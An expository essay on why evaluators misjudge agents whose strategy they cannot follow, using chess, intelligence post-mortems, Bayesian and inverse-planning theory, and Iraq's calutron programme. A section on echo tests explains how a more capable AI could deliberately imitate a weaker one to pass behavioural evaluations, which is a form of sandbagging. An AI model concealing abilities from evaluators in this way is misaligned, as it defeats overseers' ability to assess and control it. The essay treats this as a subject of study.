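# How evaluators misjudge the capability of agents whose strategy they cannot follow

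## The problem of judging behaviour one does not understand

People judge the ability of others largely by watching what they do. This works well when the observer can follow the reasons for each step, as a driving instructor can with a learner. It becomes unreliable when the observer cannot see why an agent (a person, a government, a computer program or anything else that pursues a goal) does something. Intelligence services have long faced this problem with foreign governments, and chess and Go masters face it when they comment on the games of computers that play better than they do. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, because they must judge how capable a system is, and what its goals are, partly from behaviour that looks odd to them.

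The problem typically arises when an expert watches an agent do something the expert would never do. Suppose a chess master sees a computer give up a pawn for no visible return. The move may be a mistake, or it may be a better idea than any the master had. The computer may also be playing for a draw when the master assumed it was playing to win. The move is the same in each case. The master's skill is normally enough to tell good moves from bad, but it is a poor guide here because the move looked odd by the standard of that same skill.

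### Ability, performance and aim

An evaluator is any person, institution or program that judges an agent's capability or intent. Capability is what an agent can bring about when it tries, across a stated range of tasks and conditions. The range matters because a single success may be luck, and because ability often depends on equipment. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in their textbook on AI agents, *Agentic Large Language Models*, that a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) may lack an ability that appears once engineers add software for memory or checking. An evaluator's correct finding that the model cannot do a task may therefore not hold for the whole system.

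The phrase "when it tries" needs more care with a machine than with a person. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a version that requires no will or consciousness. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, its output reliably succeeds at X over many test questions whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at X. To test whether an output is directed at X, the evaluator alters the question and checks that the output changes when the alteration matters to X and otherwise stays the same. In one of their toy cases, a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever comes next, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly, but it would also answer 57 to 20 + 20, so the correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

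Performance is how well an agent did on one occasion, while competence is the underlying ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction in the 1960s for speakers of a language, but it also applies to exams, which a student can fail from nerves despite knowing the material or pass by cheating. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the distinction with an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Even if he has the skill, he will misjudge some vases when he is distracted or the light is bad. He may also label every vase correctly without having the skill, because he has seen these vases before and memorised the answers, or because he is sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be more worn.

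Auxiliary factors are conditions outside the ability being tested that can make a competent agent fail, such as bad light or examination nerves. For language models, van Duijn and colleagues list the format of the prompt, limits on the output and the way software splits text into pieces before the model processes it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether such models have minds, concludes from such factors that one failed task rarely rules out an ability. An evaluator may keep crediting the agent with the ability as long as another explanation of the failure is more plausible than a lack of ability. This is right, but it is open to abuse, since a determined admirer can find an excuse for any failure. The excuse is useful when the evaluator can remove the suspected factor and test again, for example by turning on the lights and checking whether the person does better.

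An agent's intent is the aim its behaviour serves, whether or not it serves that aim well. A father who deliberately loses at draughts to his five-year-old looks like a weak player to a stranger who watches only the board. The stranger misjudges the father's ability by assuming he is trying to win. Such mistakes are common because how good a strategy is depends on its aim.

The remaining distinction is between process evidence, which comes from the steps an agent took, and outcome evidence, which comes from the result. Process evidence is only as useful as the evaluator's understanding of those steps. Someone who has never baked and sees a neighbour put bread dough in the refrigerator overnight cannot tell from this whether the neighbour bakes well. But they can taste the loaf the next day and judge it without knowing anything about yeast.

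Outcome evidence does not depend on the evaluator's insight, but it gives little information. The scores in *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), a test of AI models on spatial problems, show that a model fails but not why, so a second stage sorts low-scoring attempts into five kinds of failure. One such attempt had every element of the answer right except a single borderline case, while in others the model evaded the task or gave up. Someone reading the scores alone would have seen only failures. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), researchers read 900 logs of AI agents at work by hand and found patterns that scores do not show, including runs in which the reasoning was correct but the final output was wrong. Both projects needed process evidence to explain the outcomes, and evaluators can use such evidence only where they can follow the process.

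### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator who cannot follow a strategy can still approve or dismiss it, whether it is sound or unsound. The example of the baker's dough illustrates these four combinations.

| | Favourable verdict | Unfavourable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound strategy** | Correct credit: the observer trusts that the cold dough has a purpose, and it has | Underestimation: the observer concludes that the baker has ruined the dough |
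| **Unsound strategy** | Overestimation: the baker forgot the dough, and the observer admires the technique | Correct dismissal: the observer concludes that the baker forgot the dough, and is right |

Evaluators who cannot follow an agent's strategy can underestimate the agent because its behaviour makes no sense to them, or overestimate it because they mistake unexplained behaviour for depth. Both errors have famous examples in board games. Commentators at first suspected that move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 was an error. In 1997, observers read deep calculation into a pointless rook move by the chess computer Deep Blue.

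The two errors trade off against each other, since an evaluator can avoid ever being taken in by a blunder by dismissing everything strange, or avoid ever missing a good idea by seeing genius in everything strange. We can therefore learn little about an evaluator's judgement from a record of one error alone. Famous cases also come almost entirely from the two error cells of the table, because people rarely tell stories about an odd move that looked bad and was bad. Correct verdicts are less reassuring than they appear, since an evaluator who does not understand the strategy may have reached them by luck.

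Intelligence analysts can mistake foreign governments' behaviour for irrationality or cunning. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles for analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency, Heuer (1999) observes that foreign behaviour often appears irrational because analysts have projected American values onto foreign leaders. He also describes a bias towards seeing governments' actions as centrally directed and planned. An analyst with this bias takes inconsistent policies for cunning, when the cause may be weak leadership or bargaining between ministries.

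In the study of AI, Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish two corresponding errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily, and anthropocentric bias is dismissing an ability because the model does not exercise it in a recognisably human way. The two pairs do not match exactly, because anthropomorphism can also lead to underestimation. This happens when a mistake would show a lack of ability in a person and the evaluator assumes it shows the same in a machine.

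### Oneself as the model

Evaluators who cannot see an agent's reasons tend to ask what they would have done in its place. Heuer calls this mirror-imaging, which means filling gaps in knowledge about the other side by assuming that it will act as one's own side would. More generally, mirror-imaging is the assumption that another agent shares the evaluator's reasoning, values and choice of methods. In its simplest form, self-projection, evaluators expect another agent to choose what they would choose themselves.

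Predicting other agents' choices from one's own is sound when the agents are similar. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* cites a proof that people should do this, since anyone who ignored a sample of one would have to ignore a sample of any size. For example, suppose I regard every possible division of a population between two options as equally likely. The chance that a given person picks the first option is then 1/2. Once I have picked it myself, and count myself as a typical member, the chance that the next person does the same rises to 2/3 (the average of p² divided by the average of p, where p is the share of the population that picks the first option and ranges from 0 to 1).

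Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, measured how people's own preferences both help and hinder them in learning a stranger's. They asked 31 hungry volunteers to learn which snack a stranger had picked from each of 20 pairs. Each pair came up 30 times, and the feedback was right 80 percent of the time. The volunteers made more errors where the stranger's taste differed from their own, even in the last ten rounds, after learning had levelled off. Yet in simulations, artificial learners biased towards their own preferences did better on average than neutral ones. This was partly because tastes overlapped. On average, about 70 percent of participants preferred the same item in a pair, so their own taste helped them predict a stranger's. If the error can persist through 30 rounds of feedback about snacks, we should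 not expect a general or a chess commentator to stop making it after one surprise.

The argument for self-projection assumes that the evaluator and the agent come from the same population. It fails when they differ in a way that affects the choice. They may know different things, as when a driver leaves the motorway for a slow road because the radio has reported an accident ahead. They may face different constraints. A shopkeeper who sells stock at a loss looks foolish to anyone unaware of the debt due on Friday. They may also use different methods. A chess computer that examines millions of positions does not need the rules of thumb a master uses to recognise a sensible move.

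A difference in values is perhaps the hardest to notice, because one's own values seem like plain reason. In 1977 American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. According to Heuer, many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, tended to dismiss the evidence because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom it could effectively use a nuclear weapon. They were applying an American view of South Africa's interests. Heuer accepts that an analyst without insight into the other side may have no alternative to this mirror-imaging, but advises against putting much confidence in the result.

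Evaluators often compare AI systems with people in general. Human projection is the expectation that an AI system will find easy what people find easy and hard what people find hard. Van Duijn and colleagues report a counterexample from GPT-4, a language model of 2023. It decoded messages in a simple code correctly 51 percent of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. People also do somewhat better with predictable text, but a person who could decode the likely sentences would be unlikely to fail so often on the others. Later models do much better on such tasks, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

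### How the truth comes out

To say that an evaluator was wrong, someone has to find out what the agent could actually do or what it wanted. How and when people learn this varies greatly between fields, which affects the value of the evidence.

Games are the most convenient case. The rules fix the aim, so the question of intent largely disappears, and the result arrives within hours. The same players can also play each other repeatedly. But a result reflects the whole game, and strong players often survive a bad move. Judging one strange move takes deeper analysis than the commentators had at the time.

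In intelligence work, the truth may stay hidden for years and then emerge as a surprise, which leads investigators to open the files. This skews the record towards failures. Heuer notes that detailed assessments of failures are plentiful and comparable accounts of successes rare: one researcher who reviewed the literature on successes found only three with enough detail to show how the analysts had reasoned. An error rate cannot be calculated from such a record. The investigators also know the outcome, and according to the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, hindsight bias leads critics to overrate how well they would have handled the case themselves. Post-mortems can still trace the reasoning behind a particular mistake, often through documents written before anyone knew the answer.

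In an experiment, the researcher knows the answer from the start. Heuer describes one in which the psychologist Paul Slovic gave eight experienced horse-race handicappers disguised data on 40 past races. They predicted each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items of information per horse. Their average accuracy stayed the same, while their confidence rose steadily. A post-mortem could not have separated accuracy from confidence as clearly. But researchers have to build the task, and it is difficult to build one around a strategy that they do not understand either.

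Evaluations of AI systems resemble games in that a program can often check the answer and repeat the test thousands of times. But the evaluator usually wants to know what the system will do in use, and Harding and Sharadin stress that a test shows this only to the extent that its conditions resemble those of deployment. A scoring rule also does not fix a system's aim in the way the rules of chess fix a player's. A correct answer may come from the ability in question, from memorised test items or from a shortcut. Researchers can sometimes tell which by examining what information a model encodes internally and whether altering that information changes the behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues found that such evidence was still mostly absent for AI agents in interaction.

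Their book also describes how a high score can mislead. A model trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn of a journey almost perfectly. When researchers introduced unlikely but valid detours, its performance collapsed, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers.

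## What theory says an evaluator can infer

When a judge condemns a chess move, the chance that the judge is wrong depends on the player as well as the judge. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when evidence comes in, gives the size of the effect. Suppose a judge condemns 90 percent of real errors and 8 percent of sound moves. The judge watches 1,000 moves by a weak player, who errs on 20 percent of them, and 1,000 by a strong player, who errs on 2 percent.

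| | Weak player | Strong player |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 200 | 20 |
| Errors the judge condemns | 180 | 18 |
| Sound moves | 800 | 980 |
| Sound moves the judge condemns | 64 | 78 |
| All condemned moves | 244 | 96 |
| Chance that a condemned move is an error | 180/244 = 0.74 | 18/96 = 0.19 |

When the judge calls a move a mistake, the judge is right about three times in four for the weak player but only about one time in five for the strong player, despite being equally confident and having the same kind of reason. The strong player makes so few errors that false alarms outnumber them.

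When the judge condemns a move, the odds that it is an error rise by a factor of 0.90/0.08, or 11.25. For the weak player, they rise from 1:4 to about 2.8:1, and for the strong player, from 1:49 to about 1:4. If a player errs on roughly 8 percent of moves, a condemned move is equally likely to be an error or sound. If the player errs less often than that, the verdict is more likely to be wrong than the move.

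The verdict still raised the chance of an error by the strong player from 2 percent to 19 percent, which is reason enough to look at the move again. A run of condemned moves should also lower the judge's opinion of the player. If the judge does not know which of the two is playing, each condemned move multiplies the odds that it is the weak player by about 2.5, and three in a row multiply them by about 16, provided the judge's mistakes are independent.

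They often are not independent, and the 8 percent also depends on the player. Judges condemn sound moves because they do not see the point of them, and a stronger player makes more moves that they do not understand. Suppose the judge condemns 23 percent of the strong player's sound moves. The judge then condemns about 243 moves in 1,000, almost the same number as for the weak player, but only 18 of them are errors. A judge cannot tell from this count alone whether a player is weak or is strong in ways the judge cannot follow. Estimating the player's error rate requires other evidence, such as results or a better judge's assessment.

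Likewise, if commentators call a famous player's baffling moves deep whether or not they are, their praise doesn't change the odds that the moves are deep. A commentator who judges a move partly by the player's reputation, and then cites that judgment as support for the reputation, counts the same evidence twice.

### Working backwards from actions to aims

Both players in this example wanted to win, and the judge knew it. Usually an evaluator has to work out the aim as well. The cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this by running a planning calculation in reverse. A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions serve it. An observer starts from the actions and asks which goal would have made them sensible. What connects the two is the principle of rationality, the expectation that agents choose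 efficient means to their ends, given what they believe. As a formula:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the probability of the goal before the agent moved. The middle factor is the probability that an agent with this goal, in this environment, would take the actions the observer saw. In Baker and colleagues' model, the agent takes efficient routes more often than inefficient ones, and a number β sets how much more often. An agent with a high β almost always takes the best route, and an agent with β at zero moves at random.

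A small example shows how much the inferred goal depends on β. An agent gets past a wall by walking around its end instead of through a gap. If the agent is heading for goal A, the two routes are equally long. If it is heading for goal B, the route around the end is two steps longer. An agent heading for A takes either route with probability 1/2, and one heading for B walks around the end with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). Two observers initially consider A and B equally likely. After seeing the walk, the one who assumes an efficient agent, with β at 2, should put the probability of A at 0.97. The one who assumes a careless agent, with β at 0.5, should put it at 0.65. Their estimates differ because they make different assumptions about the agent's competence.

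Odd behaviour leaves more room for disagreement. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter. They built a model for each explanation. The first allowed only a single fixed goal, so it had to treat any detour as noise. The second let the goal change along the way, and the third allowed a subgoal before the final one. They also tried a crude rule that involves no planning and takes the goal to be whatever the agent last moved towards.

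They compared these models with the judgements of 16 people. Each of the 99 clips showed a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The clip stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The model with changeable goals matched the ratings best. When the dot went round a wall that had a gap in it, people lowered their estimate for the goal that the gap led to. They quickly raised it again if the dot turned towards that goal.

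The experiment tested whether people reason like the model, not whether they read real agents correctly. The viewers also had a lot of help. The instructions described the dots as members of an intelligent alien species, each moving towards a goal. The viewers could also see the whole maze, and anyone can find the shortest path through a small maze by looking at it.

To estimate how probable a chess move is if the player wants to win, an observer must know how well the move serves that aim. Somebody watching a stronger player cannot follow this. A deep sacrifice looks like a poor way to win, so the observer gives it too low a probability under "wants to win". Applying Bayes' rule correctly to that wrong probability then shifts the observer's belief towards carelessness or some other aim.

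### Why behaviour alone does not separate aim from skill

Inverse planning needs an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an evaluator cannot learn this from behaviour without further assumptions, however long they watch.

They describe an agent by two hidden parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants to take it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all of the agent's skill, blind spots and bad habits. The observer sees only the policy, π, which is what the agent does in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies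 this equation, because one planner always produces π regardless of the reward function.

Consider a chess player who moves the queen to a square where a pawn can take it. The observer sees no compensation. Here are some of the ways to account for it:

| Reading | What the player wants | How the player turns wants into moves |
|---|---|---|
| Blunder | To win | Looks for good moves but overlooked the pawn |
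| Sacrifice | To win | Saw a winning continuation that the observer cannot see |
| Thrown game | To lose | Looks for losing moves and finds them |
| Fixed habit | Nothing | Makes these moves whatever the aim |
| Literal wish | To make exactly these moves | Makes the move most wanted at that moment |
| Perversity | To avoid exactly these moves | Makes the move least wanted at that moment |

The last three rows are the chess versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. These silly-sounding readings fit the player's whole career as well as the sensible ones do, because each was constructed to match that career.

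Watching more games rules out some combinations of skill and aim. If the player wins the next twenty games, the observer can no longer believe that the player is skilled and always wants to lose. But the observer can still believe that the player wants to lose by assuming that the player is bad at losing. Any aim can be made to fit the evidence by changing the estimate of skill in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

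The paper's main contribution is to show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not help. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the player's moves, so none can be much shorter than a program for the moves themselves. The fixed-habit reading is hardly longer than that, since it adds only the statement that the player wants nothing. Reversing an explanation also adds little length, because two minus signs are enough to turn "wants to win and tries to" into "wants to lose and does the opposite of what would achieve it" without changing the moves.

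This part of the argument has a weakness, which the paper acknowledges, because program length depends on the programming language, and one can invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The proof covers languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones still does not favour the sensible explanation.

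Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the silly ones. One argument is that a full account of a person's irrationality needs many precise details. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to contain such facts. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as rational. Researchers have found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour, and individuals sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. A description of someone's aims and errors therefore includes information about whoever is describing them. These arguments give good reason to doubt that a short formula exists, though the failure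 to find one so far is weak evidence.

Nobody watching a chess game seriously considers the perverse reading, and spectators usually agree when someone has blundered. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that, since the behaviour does not settle the question, people who agree must share assumptions they did not get from the behaviour. The paper calls these normative assumptions because they include a view of what counts as reasonable. They work well enough among people, but an evaluator who applies them to a foreign government or a machine is mirror-imaging.

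### Assumptions that restore the inference

The simplest solution is to establish the player's aim from something other than the moves. A tournament with prize money gives players a reason to win, and if we accept that they are trying to, giving away the queen is evidence only about their skill. We can also use known skill to narrow down the aim. If other games show that the player never overlooks a pawn capture, the only plausible explanations left are that they sacrificed the queen to win or are losing on purpose. Either inference can fail if its assumption is false. For example, an evaluator who assumes that everyone is playing for the prize money will judge a grandmaster who was bribed to lose as weak.

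A more drastic assumption is that agents always do what best serves their aims. Economists use a version called revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. Applied strictly, it implies that the player wanted to give up the queen. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is often an acceptable approximation, but an agent that misses a goal it could have reached did not necessarily want to miss it.

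A milder version is noisy rationality, the assumption behind β in the maze experiment. The agent makes random mistakes, and makes worse ones less often. Over many games the mistakes average out, and an evaluator can infer the agent's aim. A player who lost the queen once in a hundred games and otherwise kept it safe evidently wanted to keep it. But real errors are often systematic. If a player falls into the same opening trap every time, an evaluator who assumes noisy rationality will infer that the player likes the trap, because repeating such a bad mistake by accident would be nearly impossible, and more data will make the evaluator more confident in that inference.

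Researchers have therefore built specific weaknesses into their models, such as short-sighted planning or an excessive preference for immediate rewards, and estimated the agent's weakness and goal together. This works if the model includes the agent's actual weakness, but for an unfamiliar agent, researchers must choose which weaknesses to include without knowing how it goes wrong. Another idea is to treat apparent irrationality as the best an agent could do with limited computing power in the environment that shaped it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this looks extremely hard to carry out, and that for people it wrongly equates their goals with what evolution selected for.

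The remaining fix is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. An appendix to the paper gives the example of Alice and Bob at the last stage of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand would beat it, though Bob has been playing very confidently. She can fold, or she can call, after which the better hand takes the money. She calls, which could serve either of two opposite aims. If she wants money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, she has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose.

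If Alice were a computer program, an evaluator could read her code to find her goal. A program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls when it is above one half, is trying to win money. A program that estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour, and calls when it is below one half, is trying to lose to Bob. But this method works only if a variable named something like "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning, and brains and neural networks have no such labels.

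An evaluator can also watch Alice in other circumstances, such as when she knows what Bob holds. People do this in practice, and it usually works, because they assume without noticing that her wants and her competence stay the same from one hand to the next. Such inferences are still possible under the theorem, but evaluators must justify the assumption. A wrong assumption can do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper who assumes nothing about a person's rationality cannot rule out a very large loss. Whatever the helper does, the person could have an aim, consistent with their behaviour, for which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

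### Predicting a result without predicting the moves

An evaluator who knows an agent's aim can form a well-founded opinion of the agent without understanding what it does. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) asks what a mediocre chess player believes when he thinks Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than some lesser grandmaster. He believes that a game between them is more likely to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov, and a win for the other grandmaster would be evidence against his belief. The belief does not help him predict moves, because whichever player is to move, he can only name the best move he can find himself.

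His everyday example is being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict any of the friend's turns but can be confident of arriving, even without knowing where in the city they started. This confidence depends on believing that the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. A friend who wanted the passenger to miss the flight would be just as unpredictable at each turn but would drive somewhere else.

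Nobody can always predict a stronger player's next move, because anyone who could would be able to play it and be just as strong. Yampolskiy (2019) proved a general version of this for artificial intelligence, showing that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its objectives. An evaluator should therefore expect such a system to surprise them. But surprise alone doesn't show strength, because a beginner who moves pieces at random is also hard to predict.

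Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that unpredictable steps often lead to predictable ends without intelligence. A pinball bounces unpredictably and always ends up in the hole at the bottom. *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion thread about the post, gives the similar example of a coin, where nobody can predict a single toss but about half of a long series will be heads. One answer from readers was that the odds of each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will end up, whereas predicting that Kasparov will win also requires knowing that he is trying to. Results are also evidence of capability when they stay the same while the obstacles change. If roadworks close a street, a driver takes another one and still arrives, but if someone covers the hole, the pinball stays where it lands.

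By this standard, a thermostat has a capability too. It keeps a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and crowded parties, even though nobody can say in advance when it will switch on the heating. A reliable result shows only that a system can produce that result despite the disturbances it has met so far, not what else the system can do.

The calculation that gave a probability of 2/3 after a single observation also applies to longer track records. If an evaluator starts by treating every possibility as equally likely and then sees an agent win ten out of ten games against the same opponent, the probability that the agent wins the next one is 11/12, leaving draws aside. This assumes that the record comes from the same kind of task, under similar conditions and with the agent pursuing the same aim. For example, if a friend has driven ten people to the airport, that is little evidence of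 whether the friend can find the way in another city.

Predicting a player's result against a new opponent requires a further assumption: if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will probably beat the third. In Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a character argues that Elo ratings (numbers for playing strength computed from results) predict games only because this is mostly true. The character is answering Humman, a club player who insists that no single number can capture a chess player because everyone is good at different things. Humman has lost to a visiting master, whose early castling and broken pawn wall he at first took for a mistake, and he blames luck for the defeat. His objection to ratings has some merit, because in a game where strong players beat each other in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors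 do, a record against one opponent would reveal little about results against the next. Evaluators can find out whether a game is like that by checking predictions against results, rather than relying on a player's opinion of his own style.

### What passing a test can establish

A track record shows what an agent can do when it tries, but some agents have reasons not to try. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) works out what an evaluator can establish by testing an agent that may choose its answers to mislead. Its premise is that nobody can judge a difference they cannot perceive. Each agent has a partition, which groups the things it might encounter into cells whose members look the same to it. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart everything that the other can.

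In Mahran's example, a judge marks worked solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. The judge reads only the final answer, so two solutions with the same answer look identical to the judge. The judge's partition therefore consists of ten pairs, such as the two solutions with the answer 7.

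The judge gives four examinees what Mahran calls an echo test. The judge shows each examinee a solution, and the examinee must send back one that the judge cannot distinguish from it. Here, any solution with the same final answer passes.

| Examinee | What it can tell apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full reader | Answers and reasoning | Can pass on all 20 |
| Answer reader | Answers only | Can pass on all 20 |
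| Misreader | Answers only, and takes every 8 for a 3 | Fails on the 3s or the 8s |
| Mixed reader | Answers and reasoning, but takes every 8 for a 3 | Fails on some 3s or 8s |

The full reader sees more than the judge does, but it does not have to show this. It can ignore the reasoning and return a valid solution with the same final answer. The answer reader can only do this. Their replies are then identical on all 20 solutions, so the judge cannot tell them apart.

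An examinee that draws every distinction its judge draws can act as if it saw only what the judge sees. Write J(s) for what the judge perceives in an item s, and E(s) for what the examinee perceives. Since E(s) fixes J(s), some function h gives J(s) = h(E(s)). The examinee can compute h(E(s)) and return something that the judge would see in that way. The only other condition is that a suitable reply exists for each of the judge's cells, the sets of items that look the same to the judge.

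The misreader cannot do the reverse. A solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8 look the same to it, so it gives both the same final answer, which cannot match both. The judge, who can tell 3 from 8, will catch this by presenting all the solutions but may miss it by presenting only some. If the misreader always answers 3, it fails only on the two solutions that end in 8, and a judge who picks ten of the 20 at random will leave out both about 24 percent of the time.

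Passing every item therefore shows that the examinee draws at least the distinctions the judge draws. This is only a lower bound, because an examinee exactly as sharp as the judge and one far sharper can produce the same replies. Mahran also proves that no other test the judge can mark would reveal more about which distinctions the examinee draws. Harder questions do not help if the judge cannot tell a better answer from a worse one.

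An evaluator who took failure on the test for general inferiority would underestimate the mixed reader, which fails in the same places as the misreader but follows reasoning that the judge does not. If the judge treats failure as a sign that an examinee is hiding something, the judge will accuse the misreader and the mixed reader, which are honest, and clear a full reader that is concealing what it sees.

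If a second observer reads only the reasoning, the two observers together can tell all 20 solutions apart. A full reader that wants to prove its ability can then do so, which was impossible before. But if it keeps up the pretence and goes on sending valid solutions, it fails on all ten flawed ones, as the answer reader does. The better evaluation therefore still cannot tell an agent that hides an ability from one that lacks it. In general, behavioural tests cannot detect an agent that exactly imitates a weaker one. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behavioural tests alone that an AI system lacks a dangerous ability must assume that the system cooperated.

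The same limit applies to evaluators' verdicts on moves. A judge who cannot distinguish positions where giving up a pawn works from positions where it fails must give the same verdict in both, so some verdicts will be wrong however carefully the judge thinks. Comparing the positions will not reveal this blind spot, because they look the same to the judge. Another observer helps only by seeing a difference the judge misses, so a panel of judges with identical training adds little. The result of the game can reveal the difference, since the sacrifice wins in one position and loses in the other. But players can deliberately play below their strength and not above it, so when a player may be holding back, results also establish only a minimum for their strength.

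### Where the theory stops

Mahran's proofs make the strict assumptions that an agent's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current item, with no memory of earlier ones, and that its perception is exact, so two things either look the same to it or do not. Real perception is a matter of degree, and whether the results carry over to it is an open question. Random answering is less of a problem. If an agent cannot tell two items apart and its random reply suits one with probability λ, the reply can suit the other with probability at most 1 − λ. The agent therefore passes both with probability at most λ(1 − λ), which is never more than 1/4. If the judge presents each item m times, the probability of passing every time is at most (1/4)^m.

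Exhaustive testing is the assumption that practice violates most plainly. An evaluator can test all of twenty items but can't give a language model every possible prompt, and the theory gives no estimate of how many prompts would be enough to find a pair that the model confuses. The theory also establishes that some set of replies would let a sharper agent pass as a peer, but to produce them the agent must know how the evaluator perceives things, be able to compute the replies, and want to give them. Whether any actual system meets these conditions has to be tested by experiment. The result also applies only to an agent that doesn't change. Training a model further, or adding random noise to its internal settings, produces a different agent, which may no longer conceal anything.

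Discrimination is also much weaker than competence. It is necessary for competence, because an agent that cannot tell apart two questions with no correct answer in common will get at least one of them wrong, but it is not sufficient. A beginner can see that two chess positions differ by one pawn without knowing that the queen sacrifice works in only one of them. A system that merely copies its input passes every echo test without understanding anything. This matters for language models because most can repeat a prompt word for word. By the theory's definition, they already distinguish all the prompts they can copy, so their wrong answers count as failures of competence, which the theorem does not bound. Mahran suggests asking for a paraphrase when the aim is to measure competence, but the evaluator then has to judge whether the paraphrase is good.

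## Intelligence post-mortems on capability

In the four cases below, analysts underestimated Iraq and Hamas, and overestimated a Soviet aircraft and the Russian army. Their errors came to light through weapons inspections in Iraq, a massacre in southern Israel, a Soviet pilot's defection and a failed march on Kyiv. Because all four cases are known failures, they cannot show how often analysts make such mistakes.

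### Iraq's calutrons

Before the Gulf War of 1991, outsiders could see parts of Iraq's nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected two small reactors at Iraq's declared research site, Tuwaitha. A European foundry cast large iron cores for an Iraqi state electricity company, and a Yugoslav firm built a huge complex at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad. During the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Davis and Kay, who served on the postwar inspection teams, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts had all overlooked the possibility that a country might enrich uranium for a bomb by electromagnetic separation.

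Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. An electromagnetic separator, or calutron, turns uranium into electrically charged atoms (ions), accelerates them through a vacuum and bends the beam with a large magnet. An ion of mass m and charge q, accelerated by a voltage V in a magnetic field B, follows a circle of radius

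r = √(2mV/q) / B

The heavier isotope therefore follows a curve whose radius is √(238/235) times as large, or about 0.6 percent wider. In a machine with a radius of one metre, the two beams land about 13 millimetres apart after half a circle, and each enters its own collector.

Calutrons separate isotopes very well but produce very little. The Iraqis designed their ion sources for a current of 150 milliamps, which carries about 32 grams of uranium a day, including less than a quarter of a gram of uranium-235. One such source, running 55 percent of the time and wasting nothing, would need about 300 years to collect enough for a bomb. Raising the current works poorly because the beams spread. The United States built calutrons at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, had serious trouble scaling them up, and shut most of them down afterwards because another process was cheaper.

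That history is the usual explanation for the analysts' mistake. Davis and Kay say only that the method had always seemed unpromising, and add a technical reason. A calutron works in batches, so operators have to keep stopping it, but the Iraqis used microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted manufacturing to make the machines more reliable and shorten the stops. Experts who judged the method by its wartime record did not allow for these improvements.

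Iraq also faced different constraints from the United States. It had plenty of cheap electricity, including hydroelectric capacity that stood idle much of the time, and it could start from unclassified American data. The materials, vacuum parts and electronics were not on any export-control list, and the Iraqis ordered the largest iron parts in rough form and finished them at home. They told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion, a rival method, partly because buying the supplies would attract attention. For a country that wanted a bomb in secret, an inefficient process could be a better choice than a more efficient one if its parts were less conspicuous.

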